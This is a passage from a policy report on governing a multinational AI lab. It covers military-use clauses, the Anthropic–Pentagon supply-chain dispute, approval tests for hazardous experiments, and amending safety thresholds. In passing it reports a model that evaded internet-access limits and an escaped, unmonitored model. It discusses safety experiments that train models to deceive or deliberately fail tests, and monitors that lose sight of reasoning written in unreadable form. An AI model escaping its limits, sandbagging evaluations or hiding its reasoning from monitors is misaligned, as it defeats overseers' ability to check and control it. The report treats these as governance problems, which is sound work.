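Parsonson also worries that military work makes civilian equipment a target. He cites a commercial satellite ground station in Israel, which Hezbollah hit with a missile after reportedly identifying it as a military communications site. A lab that serves one member's army could likewise give an enemy a reason to attack a data centre in another member country.

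### One model, many military jobs

Unlike a fusion reactor, a general-purpose model is useful to almost everyone in a defence ministry. Officers can use it to plan fuel deliveries, compare satellite photographs, look for flaws in the ministry's software and rank targets for an air strike, all without the lab having to change the model.

If "peaceful" means non-military, all four uses break the rule, and so does a military hospital's question about drug doses. If it means non-aggressive, the first three will usually be allowed, though the fuel deliveries could supply either flood relief or an invasion. Whether the fourth is allowed depends on whether the war is aggressive, and governments nearly always describe their own wars as defensive.

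The lab often couldn't tell from a query whether its purpose was military. A question about how much weight a bridge can bear might come from an engineer repairing it or from an officer who wants to drive tanks across it. A rule that requires approval for military purposes would therefore rely heavily on users' honesty. It would be easier to check whether the user is a military organisation, because a contract with a defence ministry leaves records, but a rule based on that would also cover military hospitals.

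A lab should need approval when the user is a military, and the government should decide based on the intended use. The rule has to cover contractors, since an army could otherwise send its queries through a consulting firm. With 100 million users, the lab couldn't stop individual soldiers from using the public version, and it isn't worth trying.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) shows how a government may react to limits it dislikes. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account from a court petition. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, but that September it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction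 except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The talks failed, and in March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, but the rest of the federal government still can, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

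Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the government's case from a CNBC interview with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael says Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. He argues that because the department's suppliers include weapons developers, a product they can't use for their work is a supply chain risk. His list of forbidden uses is longer than the two limits in Anthropic's petition, and it's unclear from public accounts which is right.

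The government's better argument is about reliability. The judges who sided with the government wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to block tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. A commander can't plan an operation that depends on a tool its supplier might restrict partway through.

Anthropic replies that the government punished it for speaking about AI safety, and that the court has expanded a law against hostile foreign actors so that it could apply to any contractor. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else, but the Pentagon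 also restricted what other companies could use. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model was too unreliable for military operations.

The courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after deployment, but the court ruled it was enough that the company trains the model and could in theory push updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

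On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court hadn't decided, though Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought it would probably agree. The second designation stands until the court rules otherwise.

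This case involves one government and an unusually bitter dispute, so it is limited evidence of how nine governments would behave. A joint lab would also be better placed, because its members would have agreed to the limits themselves. But a member that loses a vote on military use might still bar its contractors from using the lab's models, so the treaty should forbid members from penalising the lab or its customers for enforcing the agreed limits.

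The lab should also take the reliability argument seriously. It could give military users a fixed version of the model and 30 days' notice before making it refuse more requests, except when the change fixes an urgent safety problem. Only the council should be able to change which military uses are allowed.

### Four ways to write the rule

| Design | Who decides | How others could see a breach | What happens to members that object |
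|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The founders, in the treaty | Customer records and checks on contractors | Members that want military uses must find another model |
| Ban with listed exceptions | The council sets the list and management applies it | Inspectors compare a sample of the work with the list | Outvoted members must accept the list but needn't pay for the work |
| Approval case by case | The council, each time | Inspectors compare the work with what the council approved | They vote no, and enough of them can block a request |
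| Freedom for each member with its own copy | Each member alone | They probably couldn't | They can protest or leave |

A ban is the simplest option to explain to voters, and it may help the lab recruit scientists who refuse to do weapons research. It would probably have little effect on war as long as armies can buy similar models from companies. A ban would also stop members from using the lab's best model to protect their own military networks, which even many opponents of weapons work might regret. Ministers under threat may also reinterpret the text, as ESA's members did.

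Case-by-case approval gives the council the most control, but it would also produce a lot of votes. If each of the nine members made one request a month, the council would face 108 votes a year on military uses, against about two dozen on everything else. Under the stricter version of MacAskill's voting rule, the United States could veto any ally's request, while four allies would have to act together to be sure of blocking an American one. Secrecy is also a problem, because a member would have to describe its plans to eight other governments. Many members would rather use another model than ask.

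Letting each member use its own copy of the model as it likes would avoid all these arguments, but the lab would have to hand out the weights, which raises the risk of theft. A milder version would let each member decide how to use the 2,000 chips that the example lab reserves for it. This resembles the Space Station rule, and the lab could at least switch the service off. But the lab would still know little about how the chips were being used, since no army will want foreign engineers reading its queries.

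For most joint labs, a ban with listed exceptions is the best of the four, with a council vote for anything that isn't on the list. The clause might read:

> Armed forces, military intelligence agencies, weapons makers and anyone working on their behalf may use the lab's models only for purposes on the council's list or with the council's approval. The council may not approve mass surveillance, or weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. No member has to pay for military uses or supply staff for them. Queries by individuals under a public release plan are exempt.

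The first list could contain medical care, disaster relief, ordinary administration and protection of a member's own networks. Intelligence analysis and targeting would need a vote.

The second sentence of the clause could keep the United States out of the lab, because the US government has just fought a company over much the same two limits. A drafter who needs American membership could allow these uses by unanimous vote instead of banning them outright. Any member could still block them, but a frightened council might well approve them.

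### A member tests its own military networks

Suppose a founding member wants to use the example lab's newest model, with some safeguards reduced, to find flaws in the software that runs its army's supply and communications networks. Few military uses are easier to defend. Even the Department of War treated this kind of use as a special case. In May, two months after the department blacklisted Anthropic, Michael called the company's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it can find and patch such flaws.

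In its application, the member names the software, the unit responsible for it and the people who will have access. Management confirms that the purpose is on the list, approves the request and notifies the council. The notice shouldn't identify the weak systems, because each additional government that knows about them could leak the information.

The work needs 50 chips for 60 days, or 72,000 chip-hours, which costs $144,000 at $2 an hour. The chips come from the 2,000 reserved for the member, so a government that opposes military work pays nothing towards it. The member uploads copies of its software to an isolated part of the lab's data centre. The model never connects to the live networks, where a mistake could shut down real equipment. The model might have to write code that exploits a flaw to prove the flaw is real, but it is allowed to run that code only against the uploaded copies.

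The lab records a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file, and inspectors with security clearance compare a sample of the fingerprints with the application. If the member uploaded a rival's radar software, its fingerprint wouldn't match anything the member had declared. This check fails when both countries have bought the same radar, because the member could declare the software truthfully and still learn how to attack its rival.

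The same problem arises on a larger scale with ordinary commercial software. Early Glasswing partners found about 200 serious flaws each on average. If the member found as many, and three-quarters were in commercial products, it would have 150 ways into systems that hospitals and banks in other countries also use. It could get the flaws fixed or keep them for attacks.

The permission should therefore require the member to report software flaws to the manufacturer within seven days, unless nobody else uses the software. Some intelligence agencies will dislike this condition because they collect such flaws for their own operations. If a member refuses the condition, its request is no longer purely defensive and should go to the council for a vote. Inspectors can check compliance by comparing the model's findings with the member's reports to manufacturers, though this means trusting a few cleared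 people with very sensitive information.

If the member later wants to test the networks of an ally that isn't a member of the lab, it needs the ally's written consent and a council vote. Management should immediately cut off the member's access if it uses the model to attack a rival's network, as it would for any other attacker.

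## Approving hazardous experiments and changes of research direction

Some experiments are dangerous even if nobody intends to use the results. For example, a lab might train a model to design toxins just to learn whether this is possible. Such experiments belong on the list of reserved decisions, but "hazardous experiment" is too vague to trigger a vote. American officials have struggled with the same problem in biology since 2012, with their rules on "dual-use research of concern". This is research with a legitimate purpose whose results someone could directly misuse to threaten public health, agriculture or national security.

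### How the American rules pick out dangerous biology

Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes the dispute behind the early rules. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals, and researchers in the field then voluntarily halted their work.

The government's 2012 policy and a 2014 policy for universities and other institutions relied on two lists. One named 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. The other named seven experimental effects, such as helping an agent spread, resist drugs or infect new species. A project was reviewable only if it involved both a listed agent or toxin and a listed effect. Making Ebola more transmissible would qualify, but developing a faster test for it would not. Neither would making an unlisted virus more transmissible, however dangerous the result.

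Review went in four steps:

1. The researcher checks the project against both lists.
2. A committee at the researcher's institution checks the answer and decides whether someone could misuse the results.
3. If so, the institution tells the agency that funds the work.
4. The institution and the agency agree on a plan to reduce the risk.

This order keeps the cost down because most projects never get past the first step.

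In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a further review for research on germs that could cause a pandemic and have been made more dangerous. Funding agencies had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such germs to HHS, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). HHS then sent the agency a non-binding recommendation. In May 2024 OSTP, the White House's science policy office, replaced the 2017 policy and the two before it with a single policy. It covered more experiments than the old ones but fewer than an earlier proposal, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

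A year later President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a germ new and more harmful properties, and called for new rules. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, lists seven effects much like the old ones but has no list of agents. It may cover work with any microorganism or toxin that can cause harm, if that work could have "significant negative societal consequences".

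The policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of producing one of the effects. If a project only might produce one, an outside review body has to confirm that the ban doesn't apply, within 90 days where practicable. Researchers must attest in writing to their own assessment. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and a deliberately false one can lead to the loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

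One clear advantage of dropping the list of agents is that the policy can cover organisms that don't exist yet. For example, it bans funding for creating mirror organisms, microbes that would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has made one, so a list of known agents would probably have missed them. Wain-Hobson supports the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, partly because no list can cover every possibility.

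### Three reviews and forty pauses

HHS reviewed only three proposals between 2017 and GAO's report in January 2023, all from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Very little research may have been dangerous enough to refer, but GAO couldn't rule out that the screening missed some. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* quotes GAO's finding that the framework allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations". GAO recommended that HHS write down a standard for "reasonably anticipated". Fera (2023), in *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research*, adds that HHS's inspector general separately told NIH to improve its oversight.

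The government's biosecurity advisory board warned that the 2017 rules could overlook some dangerous work because they focused on germs likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. Covid shows the problem, since it kills a small share of the people it infects but spreads so easily that it devastated the world.

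The rules also depended on who funded the research. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* reports that Boston University defended a disputed study in 2022 by saying it wasn't federally funded. A joint lab largely avoids this gap because the member governments pay for everything it does.

Since 2025 the complaints have mostly been that the rules cover too much. The government paused 40 projects that year, and about half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new policy. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to altering a germ. The microbiologists' society ASM told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*,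 that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the 2026 policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The policy also gives agencies 120 days in one passage and 180 in another for what looks like the same guidance. The 120 days ended on 17 November, but a week later Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still showed no such guidance. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the flagged projects stay on hold until NIH sets its own requirements.

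Three reviews in five years and 40 pauses in one year suggest that the number of projects reviewed or paused can depend more on the definition's wording, and how officials read it, than on the amount of risky science. The two figures measure different things, though, and neither shows how many projects were dangerous. Drafters should test any definition on a few dozen real projects before putting it in a treaty.

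### A two-part test for AI

The 2026 policy will rarely apply to a joint lab's own work. It exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, unless a country or institution on the government's list of concerns takes part. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the advisory board was already considering software that could work out how to make a germ spread faster. For now, a lab could train such a model in the United States without this kind of review, so the council would have to provide its own review.

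The 2012 method, which required both a kind of agent and an effect, is the better one to copy. A rule based only on effects might catch any model that knows some chemistry, while a rule based only on the kind of system would catch every model for drug discovery. For the example lab, the two parts could look like this:

| Kind of system | Effect that requires approval | Similar work that does not |
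|---|---|---|
| Models specialised for biological or chemical design | Designs for agents or toxins that are more harmful, or harder to treat or detect, than known ones | Predicting a drug's side effects |
| Agents built to attack computers | Attacks that spread between machines without a person's decision | Finding flaws in a copy of the lab's own software |
| Systems meant to improve themselves | Changes to their own weights, goals or safeguards that no person has checked | Suggesting code for a person to check |
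| Models trained to deceive or resist control | Behaviour that survives the lab's usual methods of removing it | Testing an ordinary model for deception |
| Systems that can copy themselves or acquire money | The ability to keep running outside the lab's control | A simulation with fake money on a closed network |
| Models built to persuade | Changed political views in people who don't know they are in a study | A study with informed volunteers |

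The row on self-improvement covers single experiments, while the separate votes on automated research limit how much of the lab's work AI does. The clause might read:

> Management must get the council's approval before starting an experiment on a system in the table if the experiment is meant to produce the effect listed in that system's row, or if either of two reviewers from outside the project puts the chance of that effect at 5 percent or more. If the effect appears unexpectedly, staff must stop the experiment, secure the model and tell the council within 24 hours.

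The 5 percent is a guess, and a council could reasonably choose 1 percent for biological weapons. But a number is better than "reasonably anticipated". The 2026 policy says research has the potential for an effect if experts would expect that effect with "a non-trivial likelihood". One expert may take that to mean 1 percent and another 20 percent.

Suppose the example lab starts 2,000 experiments a year and researchers spend ten minutes on a form for each. The forms take about 330 hours a year, or two months of one person's time. If 40 experiments reach the two reviewers and each reviewer wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones, about four harmless experiments a year go to the council. With two or three hazardous ones, the council votes six or seven times a year. Using two reviewers is worth the extra votes. If each would miss a hazardous experiment 30 percent of the time, both would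 miss it 9 percent of the time, or somewhat more often in practice because they read the same description.

Researchers who want to avoid a vote will be tempted to answer "no" on the form, so the council's inspectors should check a random quarter of those answers, the most that the American policy allows. If staff wrongly answered "no" for five experiments in a year, the inspectors would have about a 76 percent chance of finding at least one.

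### Where AI differs from biology

AI has no equivalent of the list of agents. The name "Ebola" will still refer to the same virus in ten years, but a category such as "models specialised for biological design" may be of little use in two, because general-purpose models could become just as good at the same work. The clause should therefore treat a general model as belonging to a category if it scores as well as the specialised models on the same tests. The council should also review the categories every year, because the American policy's limit of four years between reviews is far too long for AI.

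AI research also produces dangerous effects that nobody planned. This happens in biology too, so the 2026 policy requires biologists to halt and report within 24 hours if their work may have crossed its threshold. But such surprises are common in AI. When OpenAI's model got around the limits on its internet access last summer to post its contest results, nobody had been studying escape, and a researcher filling in the form beforehand would truthfully have answered "no". The duty to stop and report will probably catch more hazards than the form does.

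The joint lab should punish researchers who hide a dangerous effect, but not those who honestly fail to notice one. This would depart from the American rules, which can punish a failure to recognise an unplanned result as well as a failure to report one. If researchers risk their careers over something they didn't notice, they have a reason to call every odd result harmless.

The hardest difference to handle is that AI safety research sometimes has to create the hazard it studies. Researchers have to train a deceptive model to find out whether a test can detect one. Vaccine researchers face a version of this problem, and under the American policy, reviewers should weigh the value of medical countermeasures against the possible harm. A flat ban on the effects in the table would stop much of the work that might make AI safer, just as the pause on tuberculosis and antibody projects may have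 stopped protective work in medicine.

The council should judge these experiments more by their containment than by their effect. Suppose the safety team wants to teach copies of an old model to fail tests on purpose, then see whether testers notice. The council could approve a year of such experiments with one vote if the model is weaker than the best downloadable one, the copies stay on a closed network, and staff delete them afterwards. If a copy escaped, it would then give criminals little they couldn't already make. But methods that work on a weak model may fail on a strong one, so the team will sometimes need to use the lab's newest model, which should require a separate vote.

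Secrecy is a problem for both fields. An application that explains how to build a dangerous system is dangerous too, and nine governments would hold copies. The example lab could instead let one cleared specialist from each government read the full application on the lab's premises and send the ministers a summary. The public should still learn something about the reviews. Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus but complained to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the government wouldn't publish details of the risky work it evaluated. A later GAO report found that HHS still didn't routinely publish key details about risks and safeguards, according to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*. At a minimum, the council could publish how many experiments it reviewed, approved and refused each year.

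### Defining a major research pivot

A harmless experiment can still take the lab's research in a direction its members never agreed to. In the earlier scoring, a change of research direction needed only notification, partly because it had no clear trigger. NIH (2025) defines a "change of scope" in the research it funds as a change in direction, aims, objectives or purposes, among other things. That definition would cover almost everything in an AI lab, where a team may change its objectives every month.

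The lab first needs a baseline. Each year management should give the council a research plan that lists its programmes, their purposes and the share of chip-hours for each. Three kinds of departure from the plan could count as a major pivot:

| Possible trigger | What it catches | What it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 percent of a year's chip-hours move between programmes | A shift from language models to robots | A risky new method that needs few chips | Many, such as moving chips from training to public service |
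| A new training method makes existing tests unreliable | Models whose reasoning nobody can read | A harmful purpose that the old methods can serve | Few |
| The work has a purpose that is not in the plan | A programme to build surveillance tools | A risky new method for an old purpose | Few, if the plan is specific |

Moving computation is the easiest of the three to measure but the least informative. For the example lab, 20 percent of a year's computation is about 175 million chip-hours, almost exactly what one 90-day training run on 80,000 chips uses. The council already votes on runs of that size, and a second vote would mostly duplicate the first, so a notification is enough.

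A change of training method matters more because most of the council's other votes rely on test results. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and monitors read that text for signs of trouble. If a new method let a model reason in strings of numbers that people can't interpret, the monitors would lose this evidence, even if the model behaved no worse.

To measure this loss, testers can train known faults, such as a hidden loyalty to one country, into copies of a model and count how many the lab's tests find with the old method and with the new one. With 400 planted faults for each method, chance alone would almost never produce a gap of 10 percentage points between the two detection rates.

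A definition could combine the triggers:

A major research pivot is either work towards a purpose outside the research plan or the use of a training method that makes the lab's safety tests less effective. A method meets this definition if the share of planted faults the tests find under it is at least 10 percentage points lower than when the council last approved the tests. Management needs the council's approval before either kind of work uses more than 1 percent of a year's chip-hours. It must also notify the council if it moves more than 20 percent of a year's chip-hours between programmes.

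This makes a major pivot the fourteenth reserved decision on the example lab's list. The definition compares test results with those the council last approved. Otherwise, a series of new methods could each lower test results by 9 points without triggering a vote.

Researchers will object that ministers shouldn't steer science, and that a lab may need to change course quickly when a competitor finds a better method. The 1 percent allowance addresses part of this objection by giving the example lab almost 9 million chip-hours, enough to train a model with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and learn whether the new method works.

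Management could also avoid votes by describing its purposes very broadly. If the plan lists "scientific progress" as a purpose, no project will fall outside it. The council can ask management to name three projects that each purpose would exclude, and send the plan back if management can't.

### Two proposed changes of direction

Suppose management wants its next large model to reason in numbers that people can't read, because early results suggest that this saves 30 percent of the computation. It runs a trial on 5 million chip-hours, well within the allowance. The lab's tests find 364 of 400 planted faults (91 percent) in models trained the old way but only 290 (about 73 percent) in models trained the new way. This drop makes the change a major pivot that needs a vote, even though the budget and purpose are the same.

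If the old method takes 173 million chip-hours, the new one would save about 52 million, so keeping the reasoning readable would cost roughly $104 million at $2 per chip-hour. The council could refuse the new method, or approve it once staff have built tests that find as many faults as the old ones did. The training run needs approval anyway, so management can request both in the same application, and the change of method needn't add any delay.

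In another case, management cancels a video model and gives its 40 million chip-hours to a model that designs battery materials. Management can do this without a vote because the move involves less than 5 percent of the year's chip-hours, the plan already lists materials research as a purpose, the usual tests still work, and the training run is below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The video team is furious, and one minister had promised the video model to his country's film industry. He can raise his complaint when the council discusses next year's plan.

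If the battery team later wanted to find out whether its model could design new nerve agents, that experiment would need approval under the two-part test, even if it used only 50 chips for a weekend.

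## Approving changes to the safety thresholds

Most reserved decisions at the example lab depend on a number, such as 10^26 FLOP for a training run or a 5 percent chance of a dangerous effect. If management could change those numbers, it could avoid the votes. The lab's largest run uses about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so if management raised the compute threshold to 3 × 10^26, the council would lose all four of its yearly votes on training. The same threshold helps determine which models need approval for internal use and release. Unless those models still needed approval because of a capability test, this one change could remove 12 to 16 of the council's roughly two dozen votes a year.

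MacAskill's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes to pass the project's scaling policy, but his list of nine major decisions doesn't include later changes to it. If an ordinary majority could amend the policy, the United States could loosen every threshold on its own.

### Anthropic's nine versions

AI companies already set and change their own safety thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. No one outside the company has to agree, and Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect.

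Version 3.0, from February 2026, made the largest change. Anthropic had previously promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped this promise and turned some future safeguards, such as security against most state hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

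Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on all developers together, so if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the company for abandoning commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change and considers the earlier specific commitments a mistake, was not at Anthropic when it made them.

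The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A pledge to pause is mainly useful when pausing would hurt the company's business, which is also when the company has the most reason to amend the pledge. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge, so a company can be cautious without a rule. But under Anthropic's policy, no outsider could have required that pause.

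Smaller edits can matter as much. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its third level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this change, which amended a footnote, a minor revision. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. It argued that the main weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. That may be right for a company, but a joint lab employs people from nine countries, and some of those countries' intelligence services might well ask employees for a copy of the model.

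Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in the five months after version 3.0. The July text makes clear that a doubling counts only if the overall pace of progress doubles. If a chip shortage halved the pace and automated research brought it back to normal, the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that progress would probably continue at that pace rather than accelerate. But the pace could double once the shortage ended, so member governments would want a say in how a doubling is counted.

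Some loosening was sensible. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also dropped a required safety margin that its scientists couldn't measure reliably. A council would probably have approved both changes. Reviewing five amendments a year would not overload it.

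### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that OpenAI's refusals achieve less if criminals can get the same help elsewhere.

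Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. One problem is that it ties OpenAI's standard to its weakest rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of harmful requests and a rival's stop 60 percent, OpenAI could lower its rate to 61 percent, provided it judged the overall risk about the same. OpenAI also decides for itself whether each condition is met. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

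The 2025 version also removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks. The company said the framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion needs society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replies that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part. Whoever is right, deleting a category loosens the rules more than raising a threshold does, because then no test result in that category can trigger any requirement under the framework.

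OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached its "critical" level, and it promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra seems to have reached that level before the update. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after restricting Astra, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating. Meanwhile, some Astra training continued under stricter controls and a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. The new controls may well have satisfied the promise to halt, but OpenAI made that judgment itself while planning to change the framework.

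OpenAI had good reasons to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI did not present the changes solely as a response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

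A stricter threshold might not have prevented the July incident. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Thresholds depend on the people who apply them, so a lab can weaken a threshold without changing its wording. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, though OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A joint lab's council should also approve any large cut to the staff or computing time for safety tests.

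### How treaties amend technical rules

Ordinary treaty amendments often wait years for national parliaments. Several international systems avoid this for technical rules:

| Procedure | Who proposes | Period for objection | What blocks the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated acts under the EU AI Act | The European Commission | Three months, which the Parliament or the governments can extend by three | A majority of all members of the European Parliament, or a qualified majority of EU governments |
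| Annex changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | 90 days after the executive council recommends the change | One objection sends it to the full conference, where it needs two-thirds if consensus fails |
| Tacit acceptance under the shipping safety treaty SOLAS | Any member government; two-thirds of those voting in a committee must adopt it | Normally one to two years | Objections from more than a third of governments, or from those with at least half the world's merchant tonnage |
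| Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Any member state, at least six months before the meeting | None after the vote | Failure to reach consensus or, as a last resort, two-thirds of the votes, with majorities of both developed and developing countries |

SOLAS is the best evidence that the approval procedure matters. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of governments had actively accepted it, and none of the amendments adopted from 1966 onwards were accepted by enough governments. Under the 1974 version, silence counts as acceptance, and governments have updated it regularly since. But a government that objects to a SOLAS amendment can stay outside it. A joint lab can't give its member governments that option, because it can't train one model under two thresholds.

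Even without an objection, a change under the Chemical Weapons Convention can take about a year. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals in October 2018, after the poisoning in Salisbury. The change took effect 20 months later, in June 2020. If AI efficiency triples every year, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about six in that time.

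The Montreal Protocol is the closest model for a joint lab. Adjustments bind every member without a new ratification, but they can change only the limits on chemicals the treaty already controls. Adding a chemical requires a full amendment. The separate majorities required from developed and developing countries also resemble MacAskill's stricter voting rule, since neither group can outvote the other. With only nine governments, the lab could shorten the protocol's six months' notice to 30 days.

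None of the four has an easier route for making a rule stricter. This is a serious gap for AI, because a lab may discover a danger outside office hours and need to tighten a rule before a regulator can approve the change.

### Tightening at once, loosening by vote

When OpenAI decided that Astra might be critical, it began requiring extra monitoring whenever the model used tools. A joint lab's management should be able to add safeguards like this without anyone's approval. An unnecessary safeguard wastes some time and computing power, but mistakenly loosening one might lead to an irreversible theft or attack. Management also feels pressure from competitors most directly, so it has more reason to loosen rules than to tighten them.

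The rule could read:

Management may immediately tighten a threshold, test or safeguard, but must notify the council within seven days. It may later return to the level the council last approved if it gives 14 days' notice. It needs the council's approval for any change that would let the lab do something the approved rules would have stopped or sent to a vote. A change whose effect is unclear also needs approval.

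Managers should be able to reverse their own tightening of a safety threshold without government approval, because they would hesitate to tighten one if nine governments had to agree to undo it. Any other loosening should require the same majority as other major decisions, and a government's silence should never count as a vote in favor.

The freedom to tighten safeguards also has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. If the example lab ran such monitoring on the 2,000 chips it reserves for each member, the monitoring would use about 330 of them. Management could also punish one government by tightening a safeguard only for that government. Tightening should therefore apply equally to all members, and any step that reduces a member's guaranteed service should lapse after 90 days unless the council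 confirms it.

Limits will sometimes have to rise. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and that these limits could rise as safety measures improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The asymmetric rule fits this idea well, and the council would judge the evidence.

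The council could also consider requests to change a threshold to match a rival. Anthropic similarly requires its board and the trust to explicitly approve a risk report when comparisons with other developers play a major part in its decision to proceed. Management should have to prove to the council that the rival's model is as dangerous as management claims, and any approval should end when the rival improves its safeguards.

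### Hard cases

Management may want to tighten one test and loosen another in the same package. For example, it might lower the acceptable risk for biology experiments from 5 to 1 percent and raise from 30 to 40 percent the success rate on the hacking test that stops a run. The biology change can start immediately, but the hacking change has to wait for a vote. Otherwise management could justify a dangerous loosening with a tightening that doesn't burden the lab.

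When a new test replaces an old one and the change can't be split into stricter and looser parts, the lab can run both tests on saved copies of earlier models. Suppose the old test flags 6 of 20 copies and the new one flags 8, but only 5 of the original 6. The new test is stricter overall, but the change needs a vote because the new test would have let through a model that the old one stopped. If management thinks the old test flagged that model by mistake, it can say so in its request.

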